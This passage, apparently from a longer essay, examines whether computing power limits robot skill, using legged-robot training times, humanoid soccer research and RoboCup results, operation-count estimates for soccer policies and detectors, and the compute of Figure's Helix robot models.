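Legged robots improved greatly between 2019 and 2026. Faster computers were an important reason, mainly the ones used to train the robots rather than the ones inside them.

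Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. They did all the reinforcement learning in simulation on one personal computer, and no training session took more than eleven hours. The real robot then ran 25% faster than its previous record and could get up after a fall. Running the policy once took 25 millionths of a second on one processor thread, and the policy used about 0.1% of the robot's onboard computing power. Older methods that planned each movement as the robot walked often needed an external computer.

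Training was still slow for harder terrain. The simulated robots ran on an ordinary processor, which could handle relatively few at once, while the neural network learned on a graphics processor. Moving data between the two could take fifty times as long as the graphics processor's own work. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by running the simulation on the graphics processor too. Their method repeats three steps:

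1. About 4,000 copies of the robot try to walk for roughly half a second of simulated time, all using the same policy.
2. The program combines their experience, about 100,000 steps, and updates the policy by reinforcement learning.
3. A copy that crosses its patch of ground moves on to a harder one, such as higher stairs, and a copy that gets less than half as far as it should moves to an easier one.

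After 1,500 rounds, the policy has learned from about 150 million time steps, each a fiftieth of a second long. That is 34 days of walking, but the training takes less than twenty minutes. Earlier projects had trained four-legged robots for rough terrain in 12 to 120 hours. Adding more copies helped only up to a point. If the total number of steps per round stayed the same, each copy took fewer steps, eventually too few for the program to link a fall to the actions that caused it.

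Humanoids have more joints and fall more easily, but their training times have also dropped. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two kinds of humanoid to walk on rough ground and withstand pushes on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, then ran the policies on real robots. Their method reuses old simulated experience that the usual method discards, and it learned much faster on the same card.

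In *XMimic and XSoma* (November 2026), Bohlinger and Peters reduced the training time for a similar walking task to 46 seconds, not counting start-up, using four H100 data-centre chips. The extra chips accounted for less than half of the gain. On one H100, their program took 2.5 minutes, almost four times faster than the method of Seo and colleagues on the same chip, and needed only an eighth as many simulated steps. They have so far tested the policies only in simulation.

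Some developers instead used far more computing power. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to imitate recorded human movements, such as dancing and crawling, on 128 graphics processors for a week, or about 21,000 processor-hours. More processors, more recordings and a larger network each improved the results. The largest network successfully imitated 99.6% of movements of kinds it had not trained on, compared with 98.0% for the smallest. According to *QTOP* (2026), a similar system, Humanoid-GPT, used 15,000 processor-hours, three-quarters of them on 384 separate policies that its developers then merged into one.

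The largest SONIC network has only 42 million parameters, so running it fifty times a second takes about 4 billion operations a second. If each processor did 10 trillion useful operations a second during training, training took as much computation as running the trained network for more than 5,000 years.

Less than a year later, a better method made most of that training unnecessary. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to predict how the robot's body responds to commands. A program can use this network to calculate how to improve each command, whereas the usual method estimates this from many noisy attempts. After three hours of training on one graphics processor, the SuperMimic policy failed on 25 of 129,514 test movements, while SONIC's failed on 179. Training took less than a thousandth of SONIC's processor-hours, on a chip at most 5.5 times faster. Within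 weeks, *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) refined the method to learn a smaller set of forty recordings in 3.4 minutes on an RTX 4090, compared with about an hour and a half for an early reimplementation of SuperMimic.

### Whether computing power was the bottleneck

Robots and computers both improved in the 1990s, but this is weak evidence for Moravec's view, because cameras, motors and programming methods were improving too. Chess gives better evidence. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, so chess programs were never limited to 1 MIPS. In 1977 a program running on a computer about twenty times as fast as earlier chess computers won the Minnesota Open against strong human players. Chess programs improved steadily during the decades when robots hardly improved. Chess suits fast computers unusually well, but Moravec was probably also right about robot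 vision. At 1 MIPS, a single image nearly filled the computer's memory and took seconds just to scan, so no program, however clever, could have made a robot with that computer see in real time.

The evidence from legged robots is different. ANYmal used only a thousandth of its onboard computing power to set its speed record, so a faster computer would not have helped. Computing power did limit training, but SuperMimic used a better method that needed less than 0.1% of SONIC's processor time. The soccer argument works only if skill is evidence of a powerful onboard computer, and skill at running and balancing clearly isn't.

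Faster training also helps researchers find better methods, an effect that Moravec's staffing model left out. Seo and colleagues explain that engineers train a policy, watch it fail on a real robot, correct the simulator and train again. If each round takes fifteen minutes instead of several days, a small team can try far more ideas. Some of the improvement that seems to come from better software therefore comes indirectly from faster hardware.

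Computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to robots handling objects, even in training. Epoch AI found that, up to mid-2025, the largest models for this work typically used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models of other kinds. Many of the strongest came from companies that also build those larger models and could have used more compute if they had expected it to help enough. Epoch AI thinks the robots' hardware and a shortage of data from robots are more likely to be the limits.

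## Laboratory experiments with humanoid soccer players

Several laboratories have published how well their soccer robots perform and what programs the robots run, so we can estimate how much computing a given level of skill takes. The first of these robots couldn't see the ball for themselves, and the newest still play a much reduced version of the game.

### DeepMind's miniature players

The Robotis OP3 is a humanoid 51 cm tall with 20 joints and the processor of a small office computer. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained it at Google DeepMind to play one-against-one soccer on a pitch five metres long (*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

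Teaching the whole game at once didn't work. Simulated robots rewarded only for goals learned to roll along the ground to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the researchers penalised lying on the ground, the robots learned to get up and then stood still. So the researchers first trained two policies, one to get up and one to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A third policy then learned the full game. It had to imitate whichever of the two earlier policies suited the moment until it was scoring well enough.

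The third policy learned by self-play, against copies of itself saved earlier in training. Only the first quarter of those copies served as opponents, because including later, stronger ones made learning unstable. The simulator pushed the robots at random, hung extra weights on them and delayed their measurements. Without these disturbances, policies that worked in simulation made the real robot fall every step or two.

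With the final learned policy, the OP3 walked nearly three times as fast as with the movement scripts available for it, turned four times as fast and got up in 63% less time. Its kicks from a standing start were no harder than the scripted kick, but with a run-up they were 34% faster than the scripted kick. The scripts were a weak baseline because they replay fixed movements regardless of where the ball is. However, the robot fell in 3 of 13 turning trials with the learned policy and in none of 10 with the script.

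The robot also learned some tactics that nobody had programmed. In ten tests where a motionless opponent had the ball, the robot first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, then approached. When the opponent stood between the robot and the ball, the robot walked around the opponent every time and scored in nine of ten tests.

But fourteen motion-capture cameras around the pitch tracked reflective markers on the ball and both players, and a computer sent the positions to the robots by radio, so the robot did not have to see anything. It still scored in only 29 of 50 real attempts that began with it lying face down, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation.

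### Replacing motion capture with a camera

A year later, *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Wulfmeier et al., 2024) described a policy for the same robots that used images from the webcam in the robot's head, so the simulator now had to produce realistic pictures. The researchers took 250 to 300 photographs of the pitch and trained a network to render the scene from any viewpoint, then drew the ball and the opponent on top. They made four of these scene models, with different lighting and furniture, so that the policy would not depend on one background.

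The policy received images of only 40 by 30 pixels, because larger ones would have taken longer to process on the robot. These were enough for it to learn to turn the robot's head to follow the ball, although it earned no reward for doing so. The policy also had a memory, and after the robot had kicked the ball out of view, the researchers could still read a fairly accurate estimate of the ball's position from the network's internal values.

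In simulation, the robots that relied on cameras scored slightly more often than robots that were given exact positions (86% of attempts against 82%) and walked just as fast. On the real pitch, the camera robots scored in 40% of attempts, against 58% with motion capture. They had only 20 real attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference. Tirumala and colleagues attribute the drop partly to changes in lighting and to motion blur, which their simulator did not reproduce well enough.

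### The Booster T1 and imperfect vision

Wang and colleagues, the team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, used no simulated pictures. Their 1.2-metre Booster T1 has one camera unit on its head and an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, an onboard computer made for robots. A detector on the Jetson processes 25 images a second. The policy, which commands the joints 50 times a second, receives the positions of the ball and the goal instead of pictures.

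The simulator therefore only had to produce positions with the same kinds of error as the real camera's. The typical error was about 15 cm plus 12 cm for every metre of distance, so a ball five metres away could easily appear 80 cm from its true position. The position arrived 116 milliseconds late on average, and the detector missed the ball in a tenth of images even at close range. The simulated training included all these faults.

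One part of the network, the encoder, compresses the last second of observations into 64 numbers. A second part combines these with the newest observation and chooses the joint commands. A third part reconstructs the ball's true position. It cut the typical error from 34 to 19 cm when trained together with the encoder, but when the researchers trained it afterwards, its estimates were no better than the raw detections.

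The researchers used recordings of human movement to teach the robot a human style of moving. They trained another network to distinguish the robot's movements from the recordings, and rewarded the policy for movements that this network classified as human. They also penalised the policy for responding differently to mirror-image situations. Without that penalty, the robot used mostly one foot and walked around the ball whenever the ball was on the wrong side.

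The team tested the real robot on a pitch 14 metres long, with ten attempts from each ball position. It scored in about 80 to 90% of attempts from the front of the field and 60 to 70% from the back, where an error of more than ten degrees sends the ball wide. The robot could kick again as long as the ball stayed in play, so an attempt could include several shots. It never fell in these tests. In simulation, the robot did worse when the ball lay directly between it and the goal, because it had trouble choosing which foot to kick with.

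The researchers then compared the learned policy with the program of a RoboCup runner-up, which follows hand-written rules and uses the walking controller supplied with the robot. Both started 1.5 metres from the ball. The rule-based program took about two seconds to kick when it was already facing the goal, but about five when the goal was behind it, because it had to walk around the ball and line up. The learned policy took about 1.5 seconds from every direction. It made the kick part of its last step, and if the goal was behind it, it could pivot on one foot and hook the ball backwards. The rule-based program was slower because of how it moved, and a faster processor would not have enabled it to do the hook kick.

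When simulated tests hid the ball for up to 0.3 seconds just before the kick, the robot still scored in more than half of trials. After longer gaps, the kicks it did make were much less accurate. The real robot stopped chasing the ball after about 0.6 seconds without seeing it and began turning to search. It searched sensibly from the edge of the field, first facing the middle, then walking there and turning on the spot to look in every direction.

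Moving balls were much harder for the robot to score with. The researchers rolled a ball across its path, three metres in front of it. When the ball moved slower than 0.5 m/s, the robot scored more than half the time. At higher ball speeds, it took longer to reach the ball and scored less often. Even a gentle pass between two people travels several times faster than 0.5 m/s.

A faster computer might shorten the delay a little. The robot finishes processing an image every 40 milliseconds. If the detector works on one image at a time, it accounts for at most 40 of the 116 milliseconds, and the rest comes from the camera and from passing data between programs. The wheeled robots of Behnke and colleagues had a similar delay in 2004, so two decades of faster processors have not removed the problem. Better engineering may reduce it. *HierKick* (2026) reports a delay of about 20 milliseconds for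 a soccer robot in which a "coach" policy issues instructions five times a second and a second policy turns them into movement 50 times a second.

### A second learned striker and a programmed one

Xu and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, also used a Booster T1. In simulation, poor vision reduced scoring only slightly once a policy had been trained to cope with it. Their teacher policy, which had perfect vision, scored in 81.1% of attempts. The student scored in only 52.3% when it had just imitated the teacher, but in 79.5% after the final round of reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining misses in simulation therefore had another cause, presumably the kick itself.

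The real robot made only 15 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 90%, and we can't tell whether the Texas policy is better or worse than the Tsinghua one.

Engineers programmed ARTEMIS's movements instead of having the robot learn them. Its control program computes a smooth path for the foot in every step. For a kick, the program shifts the midpoint of that path so that the foot reaches its top speed, about 3.2 m/s, at the ball. Wang and colleagues at UCLA placed balls around the field and recorded 50 kicks. Of these, 46 went within 15 degrees of the intended direction and 42 went into the goal. These results are about as good as those of the learned policies, although the distances differed.

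ARTEMIS can also pass, which the learned strikers can't. To find a target for a pass, the program draws lines from the ball through the corners of the goal and past the edges of each opponent, and adds the boundaries of the field. Any three lines that form a triangle enclose an open space. The program fits a circle into each triangle and scores the circle by its size and its distance from the goal, teammates, and opponents.

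This takes very little arithmetic. With two opponents there might be a dozen lines, which make 220 sets of three. Even at a thousand operations per set and 60 decisions a second, the program would need about 13 million operations a second. The tactics are crude, but they were enough to win a tournament.

### Running compute

The papers give enough detail to estimate how much computing these robots use. At two operations per connection, a simple network with P connections that runs f times a second needs about 2 × P × f operations a second.

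DeepMind's OP3 policy has 267 inputs, three layers of 256, 256 and 128 units, and 40 outputs. That makes about 170,000 connections. At 40 Hz it needs

2 × 170,000 × 40 = 1.4 × 10^7 operations per second,

or 14 million. The Tsinghua policy is larger because of its memory. If the T1 has 23 joints, as in the Texas study, each observation contains 82 numbers, and a second of them makes 4,100. The encoder's first layer has 1,024 units, so that layer alone has 4.2 million connections, out of about 4.5 million in the whole policy. At 50 Hz this comes to

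2 × 4.5 million × 50 = 4.5 × 10^8 operations per second.

The formula doesn't work for the detector, because a vision network applies the same connections repeatedly across the picture. The Tsinghua team used YOLOv8s, which has about 11 million connections. Its developer, Ultralytics, says it needs about 2.9 × 10^10 operations for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. At 25 images a second, that is about 7 × 10^11 operations a second. ARTEMIS used a larger version, YOLOv8m, cut to about 80% of its size. If the number of operations fell in proportion, this detector needs about 6 × 10^10 per image, or nearly 4 × 10^12 a second at 60 images a second.

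| Robot | Program | Runs per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP3 | Policy, with motion capture | 40 | 1.4 × 10^7 |
| Booster T1 (Tsinghua) | Policy | 50 | 4.5 × 10^8 |
| Booster T1 (Tsinghua) | Detector | 25 | 7 × 10^11 |
| ARTEMIS | Detector | 60 | 4 × 10^12 |

These figures leave out some smaller programs, such as those that track the robot's position on the field, and the computation that turns ARTEMIS's two camera images into distances. They also measure what the engineers chose to run, which may be far more than the task needs. DeepMind's camera robots played using images with about 1/340 as many pixels as the standard input for these detectors, although only on one small indoor pitch.

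On the T1, seeing takes about 1,600 times as much computing as moving. This agrees with Moravec's argument about the senses but counts against the idea that movement also takes a lot of computing. Balancing on one leg, timing the kick, and remembering where the ball went together take less than a thousandth of the total computing.

That total is well within the Jetson's capacity and small compared with the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain was 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps a third of that goes to vision and movement. The T1 uses less than 1/400 of that third.

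Kicking a ball takes more computing than some kinds of reasoning and less than others. The T1 plays soccer worse than a person, yet it uses at least 100,000 times as much computing as the ordinary computers that matched people at chess around 1990, so the resource claim looks right when the T1 is compared with those computers. But even with its detector included, the T1 uses less computing than Deep Blue did, and less than a hundredth of the estimated computing used by the language model that solved open problems in mathematics. The comparison with the language model matters most for general intelligence, and there the resource claim fails at the level of skill these robots have reached.

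The OP3 also shows that an operation count is a poor guide to speed. Its policy needs about 340,000 operations for each decision, which even a modest processor can finish in well under a millisecond. Yet the robot often failed to produce a command within its 25-millisecond limit. The policy's arithmetic was almost certainly not the reason. Haarnoja and colleagues say that they had not optimised the control software for speed, and that a higher control rate would probably have improved the robot's play.

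### Training compute

Training took far more computing than playing. The Tsinghua team ran 16,384 simulated robots at once on eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors for about a day. A V100 can do about 1.5 × 10^13 operations a second at standard precision, so the training used at most

8 processors × 86,400 seconds × 1.5 × 10^13 = 10^19 operations.

The finished policy would have to run for about 700 years to use as many operations as its training did. But the training used only about a hundred-thousandth of Erdil's 10^24 for general intelligence. The estimate for the T1 leaves out any earlier versions that failed and the training of the detector, which the team adapted to soccer with about 30,000 labelled images.

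DeepMind's robots took longer to train. The three policies together needed 3.1 billion time steps, or two and a half years of simulated play. Training them one after another would take ten days. Haarnoja and colleagues don't say what hardware they used, so these times can't be converted into a number of operations. Training from images was slower still, because the simulator had to render one at every step. Tirumala and colleagues saved time by reusing experience from earlier experiments, including ones with different policies and settings.

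A lack of training compute does not seem to be keeping these robots from playing better. Eight processors for a day is little by current standards, less than a hundredth of the processor-hours used to train SONIC. If ten times as much training were enough to make the T1 good at intercepting passes, a company of ByteDance's size could easily have paid for it. The Tsinghua team blames the narrow range of skills mainly on the training goal. Rewarding a policy for scoring does little to teach it when to keep the ball.

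### Dribbling, opponents and teammates

The Tsinghua policy ignores other players and can't dribble or stop a pass. In matches, a hand-written program handles the rules and teamwork, and switches on the learned policy only when a robot is the main attacker, is close to the ball and has enough clear space in front of it.

Other laboratories have since added some of the missing skills. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move, dribble, trap and kick on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. One network learned to reproduce about two and a half hours of recorded human soccer movements, and a second learned to generate similar movements from a short list of numbers. The soccer policy then adjusted those numbers instead of commanding each joint directly, so even its early mistakes looked humanlike.

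In simulation, this policy succeeded in 97% of kicking trials, 90% of dribbling trials and 83% of trapping trials. A policy trained with the same rewards but no human recordings succeeded in 95% of trapping trials but none of the dribbling trials. On the real robot, however, motion capture supplied the ball's position, as it had for the OP3. The policy also needs an input specifying which of the four skills to use.

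Shooting has improved as well. According to *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), the best result reported for a full-sized humanoid is an average miss of 0.73 metres from a target three metres away, with the ball travelling at up to 13.1 m/s. That is a hard shot, but the error is about 14 degrees.

Opponents remain the biggest difficulty. In *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning* (2026), a simulated robot dribbled to its target in every trial on an empty pitch and in 96% of trials with one stationary obstacle, but did much worse when an opponent attacked the ball. ARTEMIS has trouble detecting other players. On a set of difficult test images, its detector found 90% of the balls but only 37% of the robots, and about two-thirds of its robot detections were false. The team added a second program that uses the camera's distance measurements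 to detect nearby objects. This program missed no obstacles in three test runs, but the obstacles were all stationary.

It is hard to say how much more computing all this would take. Telling a policy where the other players are takes little. The OP3 policy received its opponent's position and speed as 4 of its 267 inputs, and learned to use them to block shots. If the Tsinghua policy received the same four numbers for each of the 21 other players in a full match, and remembered them for a second, it would need only twice as much computing, about 9 × 10^8 operations a second. Using that information well may take a much larger network. There is a slight hint of this in DeepMind's preliminary trials of two against two, where the robots learned to leave the ball to a teammate who was closer but also became less agile.

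The T1's detector becomes less reliable beyond seven metres, so seeing across a full-sized pitch would take more computing. To see a ball at 28 metres as clearly as one at seven, the robot would need four times as many pixels in each direction, and so about 16 times the computing, or 10^13 operations a second. It would need less if it looked closely at only part of the picture, as people do. The 10^13 figure is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a whole brain, but only about a thirtieth of the central estimate for what a brain devotes to seeing and moving. For step 1 of the soccer argument to hold at that central estimate, anticipating other players would have to take many times more computing than everything these robots now do.

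## What robot soccer matches show

In a match, robots have to deal with opponents and teammates as well as the ball. RoboCup has organised robot matches since 1997 and aims for a team of fully autonomous humanoids to beat the most recent World Cup winners by 2050. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) reports that the founders chose soccer in the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because they thought chess was too abstract to be challenging enough.

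The organisers have treated 2050 as a goal rather than a prediction. In 2019 Peter Stone, then RoboCup's president, joked in theScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports* that AI researchers should set such dates for after their retirement, because the dates are so uncertain. The current president, Ubbo Visser, was more confident when he opened the 2026 tournament. Yeon (2026) quotes him in *They Fall, Get Up and Shoot* as saying the robots will be able to beat the champions by 2050.

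Forecasts in this field have also been too pessimistic. In the same 2019 article, the roboticist Jacky Baltes thought it might be 40 years before a humanoid beat a child in a race, but seven years later a humanoid ran 100 metres in less time than Usain Bolt.

### The tournaments of 2025 and 2026

Tsinghua University's team, Hephaestus, won the adult-size humanoid tournament at RoboCup 2025 and the five-a-side tournament at that year's World Humanoid Robot Games. Its software included the learned striker of Wang and colleagues. The team scored 76 goals and conceded 11 across the two events. However, only four teams entered the adult-size tournament at RoboCup that year, according to *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Irving, 2026).

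In 2026 the equivalent division had 22 teams, and Tsinghua won again. Tsinghua University (2026) reports that it beat China Agricultural University 6–2 in the final, after the score was 1–1 at half-time.

More teams could enter because they no longer had to build a robot. Many bought the Booster T1, and in the division for medium-sized robots, all sixteen teams used its smaller relative, the Booster K1. B-Human, a joint team of the University of Bremen and the German research centre DFKI, won that division. The team won its eight games by a total of 73 goals to 3, according to the scores in Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026), *B-Human '26*.

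The matches were close to a controlled experiment because the teams had the same model of robot, with much the same motors, batteries and onboard computer. Most of the difference between them must therefore have come from software. DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026) says that many teams relied on movements supplied by the manufacturer, while B-Human trained its own policies for running, shooting and standing up. B-Human also had years of experience with passing and positioning from an earlier robot.

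### Eleven a side

On 5 July 2026, after the official competition in Incheon, South Korea, B-Human beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0 in the first match between two teams of eleven humanoids. The K1 is about 95 cm tall and weighs 19.5 kg, though RoboCup called the teams "full-sized". The field was 22 by 14 metres. A standard pitch for people is about 105 by 68 metres, or 23 times the area.

The match lasted one half, which Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026) gives as 45 minutes. That figure may just be the length of a half in human soccer, since B-Human's ordinary matches that year typically lasted 20 minutes in total.

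Nobody steered the robots during play, but they exchanged radio messages about their own positions and the ball, which human players can't do. The league allows each team 12,000 messages a game, or about ten a second in a 20-minute match.

Hasselbring and colleagues don't report how many times robots fell in the eleven-a-side match. Across the whole tournament, Yeon saw robots collide and knock each other over. The robots chose their own actions, and many got up by themselves, but people had to drag some off the field and move goalkeepers caught in the net. Some robots also didn't notice the ball or the referee's signal to start.

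### How the winning team coordinates

B-Human's robots learned to walk, kick and stand up by reinforcement learning, but people wrote the rules for their teamwork. Each robot works out a plan for the whole team from the positions its teammates last sent. The robots choose a formation by majority vote, and each then calculates which player should fill each place.

B-Human tries to assign players to positions so that the longest walk is as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. Its old program compared every possible assignment. Six field players can fill six positions in 720 ways, but ten can fill ten in 3.6 million ways, and comparing them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The robots update their plan 60 times a second, so they have only about 17 milliseconds for each update.

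The team solved this with a better algorithm instead of a faster computer. The new program ranks the 100 distances between players and places from shortest to longest, then replaces them with powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Each power of two is larger than all the smaller ones added together, so the assignment with the lowest total also keeps the longest walk as short as possible. A method published in 1955 finds that assignment quickly. The program now runs in well under a millisecond, about 7,000 times faster than before.

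Choosing a pass is even simpler. For each teammate, the robot multiplies its estimates of the chance that the pass will succeed and the chance that the teammate will then score. If a pass has an 80% chance of arriving and the receiver has a 30% chance of scoring, the pass has a 24% chance of leading to a goal. The robot makes the pass unless a direct shot is more likely to score.

Hasselbring and colleagues note that this design resembles those used by simulated and wheeled soccer teams more than 20 years ago. Teamwork good enough to win in 2026 therefore takes very little computing. But the robots track only opponents they have seen recently, and although defenders mark dangerous opponents, they don't infer what an opponent intends. Their success therefore doesn't show how much computing a robot would need to anticipate people.

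### Robots against people

Stone has played against robots at RoboCup for years. In Sydney in 2019, he and four other scientists beat the winners of a league for wheeled robots 4–1, with Stone scoring all four goals. The way the robots shared the ball and moved into space impressed him, and their one goal came from a good long pass. But he told theScore that "we can still pass the ball around them." He said it was getting a little harder each year, though possibly because the scientists were getting older.

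People also beat the winning humanoid team at RoboCup 2025. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee who played in the match, said in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the robots were "surprisingly fast". In informal tests, Tsinghua's robot striker occasionally beat a human goalkeeper.

The older match, in which wheeled robots played five scientists, is probably better evidence about perception and teamwork. Humanoids may lose to people simply because their legs are short and slow. The wheeled robots didn't have to balance or walk, and they still lost to scientists who could pass around them.

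Penalty kicks remove most of the difficulty of dealing with other players. At a technology fair in Shanghai in June 2026, eight robots or groups of robots took turns as striker and goalkeeper. Chen Aiping (2026) reports in *A Humanoid Robot "World Cup" at a Technology Fair* that the robots kicked autonomously. Some scored, but others missed the goal, sent the ball to the referee or tripped over it. Li Lei, who heads a robotics company in Hangzhou, told Chen Aiping that robots might rival professionals at a single kick, but that a match is much harder because it requires countless decisions. The misses in Shanghai suggest that he overestimates robots even at single kicks.

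### The distance from human play

B-Human's robots move at up to 2 m/s, a slow jog for an adult. *Booster Lab* (2026) reports the same top speed for a different learned policy in trials on a real humanoid. This slowness is less obvious on a small field. A K1 at top speed could cross the 22-metre field in 11 seconds, about as long as a fast professional takes to run the length of a full-sized pitch.

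| Measure | Humanoid robots | People (rough figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed in soccer | 2 m/s | Amateurs 7 m/s, professionals 9 to 10 m/s |
| Hard shot | 13 m/s | Amateurs 20 m/s, professionals 30 m/s |
| Length of a match | 20 to 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Field | Up to 22 × 14 m | About 105 × 68 m |

*Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* reports the shot as a laboratory result, not one from a match. Robots come closest to amateurs on this measure, though an amateur would presumably aim better.

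Endurance is harder to compare because the organisers decide how long a match lasts. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, B-Human played two 15-minute halves. A robot that ran at 2 m/s for all 30 minutes would cover 3.6 km, whereas a human midfielder often covers about 10 km in a match.

Hasselbring and colleagues do not report what share of B-Human's passes reached a teammate. The robots can pass along the ground well enough to win, but they can't yet track a ball in the air, which rules out most crosses, headers and long passes.

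### What is holding the robots back

Motors no longer seem to prevent a humanoid from running fast in a straight line. The robot that beat Bolt's time averaged 11.6 m/s, faster than any soccer player. But a soccer player also has to brake, turn and kick. A K1's motors and legs are too small to produce a professional's shot, whatever computer the robot carries.

Durability matters more as robots become larger. In tests reported in *Booster Lab*, a humanoid stayed on its feet when a swinging or falling 10 kg ball hit it with an impulse of up to about 50 newton-seconds. A 75 kg player jogging at 3 m/s has a momentum of 225 newton-seconds, so a collision that transferred even part of that could knock the robot over. The player could get hurt too. RoboCup's *Newsletter #2* sets out a cautious plan for two future divisions, one for robots that could play with children up to age ten and another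 for robots that could play with teenagers and adults.

The University of Texas team finished fourth of 22 in Tsinghua's division, but Irving reports that its robots had trouble working out where they were and finding the ball on a field larger than the one at home. More computing might help with this, because a robot could process sharper images, but it would not have fixed the team's other problems. On free kicks, the team's program repeatedly had robots attempt passes when no teammate was on the field, and its striker took so long to line up shots that defenders could block them.

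Teams also have little experience of real matches. B-Human had played only two eleven-a-side matches by October 2026, and many teams had worked with their new robots for less than six months.

Roboticists disagree about which problem matters most. In 2019 the humanoids' bodies were clearly the main problem, since they could kick only from a standstill and each had a person walking behind it. Booster Robotics says in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (Jiang, 2026) that researchers now agree on standard hardware, which Booster sells, and that this lets teams concentrate on perception, decisions and teamwork. But Rossi thinks committing to a single model could hold the league back, because today's best robot may be out of date in a year or two.

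The two finalists in the medium division also have different priorities. Tobias Jagla of HTWK Robots says in HTWK Leipzig's *Robot football* (2026) that his team has mainly practised movements and will work on strategy next. B-Human already has the strategy and wants above all to track and play balls in the air.

Liu Hong of GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, told Chen Aiping that soccer robots need a great deal of computing power, as well as fast networks to send sensor data to the cloud and receive decisions. GSMA's members sell such networks. *After the World Cup, It Is the Robots' Turn* (Wei, 2026) reports that the rules in Beijing prohibited remote control and any kind of "remote brain". Under those rules, B-Human won 21–1, 21–1, 24–0 and 13–3. Cloud computing might still help robots play much better, but the best current teams do without it.

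### What a result reveals about computing

Current humanoids meet the lowest of the three standards of play, since they can find a ball and kick it without help. They fall short of the amateur standard because they are too slow and can't play a ball in the air, and they lost to people in 2025. A team that could beat the World Cup winners is much further away. Chen Meiru, a refereeing official at the Beijing games, warned that anyone expecting a World Cup might be disappointed. She compared the robots' progress to a baby learning to walk and growing into a youth player.

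A match sets an upper limit on the computing that a given level of play requires, because robots that win without outside help must have enough computing power on board. But the minimum could be far lower. Before B-Human changed its assignment program, eleven-a-side teamwork might have seemed to need a processor about nine times as fast as a desktop computer's. After the change, the same task needed less than a thousandth of that speed.

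Losing doesn't set a lower limit either, because a robot can lose through weak motors or a mistake in its free-kick program. A more direct test would be to give B-Human's robots slower and slower processors and see when they started to lose to teams they now beat. But the result would apply only to B-Human's current software, and someone might write a program that plays as well on a slower processor.

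## General-purpose robot models and the value of more computing

The RoboCup champions can't fold a shirt, because engineers wrote or trained every program in them for soccer. General intelligence covers a wide range of tasks, and giving a robot that range one skill at a time could take decades. In *Software and Hardware for General Robots*, Jang (2020) counted about 14 skills in 36 seconds of video of someone opening a package of dates, such as adjusting the grip when the package slipped. Google's robotics teams had needed two to three years to build a system for one of these skills, picking up objects. At that pace, the other 13 would take them 26 to 39 years.

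Many developers now train one network on many tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. Its developers start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet images and text what objects such as cups and drawers look like. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, each labeled with a description of the task.

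### One large network and one small one

A network that can recognise most household objects is usually too slow to control fingers, and faster networks recognise too few objects. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, combined the two kinds in February 2025. Figure's *Helix* describes a system in which the larger network has 7 billion connections and runs seven to nine times a second. It condenses the camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction into a list of numbers that represents what the robot should do. The smaller network has 80 million connections and runs 200 times a second. It uses the newest image and the latest list to set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head, which together have 35 degrees of freedom.

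The small network runs without waiting for the large one, so if a cup slips between two updates, the robot can correct its grip while still using the old list. Figure built the same delay into the training so that the small network learned to work with slightly outdated lists.

Both networks learned from about 500 hours of remote-controlled operation. When someone told the robot to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus, a connection it presumably learned from internet data. Figure says the robot picked up thousands of objects that were not in its training data, but gives no success rate.

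The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor with a third network for balance and coordination, which has 10 million connections and runs 1,000 times a second. This network learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and from simulation. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In a four-minute video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher without help, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands are full.

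The sizes and rates allow a rough estimate of the computing. The balance network takes in joint measurements and no images, so the formula for the soccer policies (2 × connections × runs per second) should be about right. The other two networks cut each image into pieces, or tokens, and apply their connections to every piece. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, say that robot models typically use tens to a few hundred tokens for each image. With 100 tokens, the large network needs

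2 × 7 billion × 100 × 8 = 1.1 × 10^13 operations per second.

| Network | Connections | Runs per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the scene and instruction | 7 billion | 8 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Moving the arms, hands and head | 80 million | 200 | 3.2 × 10^12 |
| Balance and coordination (Helix 02) | 10 million | 1,000 | 2 × 10^10 |

Figure has not published its token counts, so the first two rows could be several times too high or too low. If both networks use the same number of tokens per run, understanding takes 3.5 times as much computing as movement, so movement would take more only if the small network used over 3.5 times as many tokens per run as the large one.

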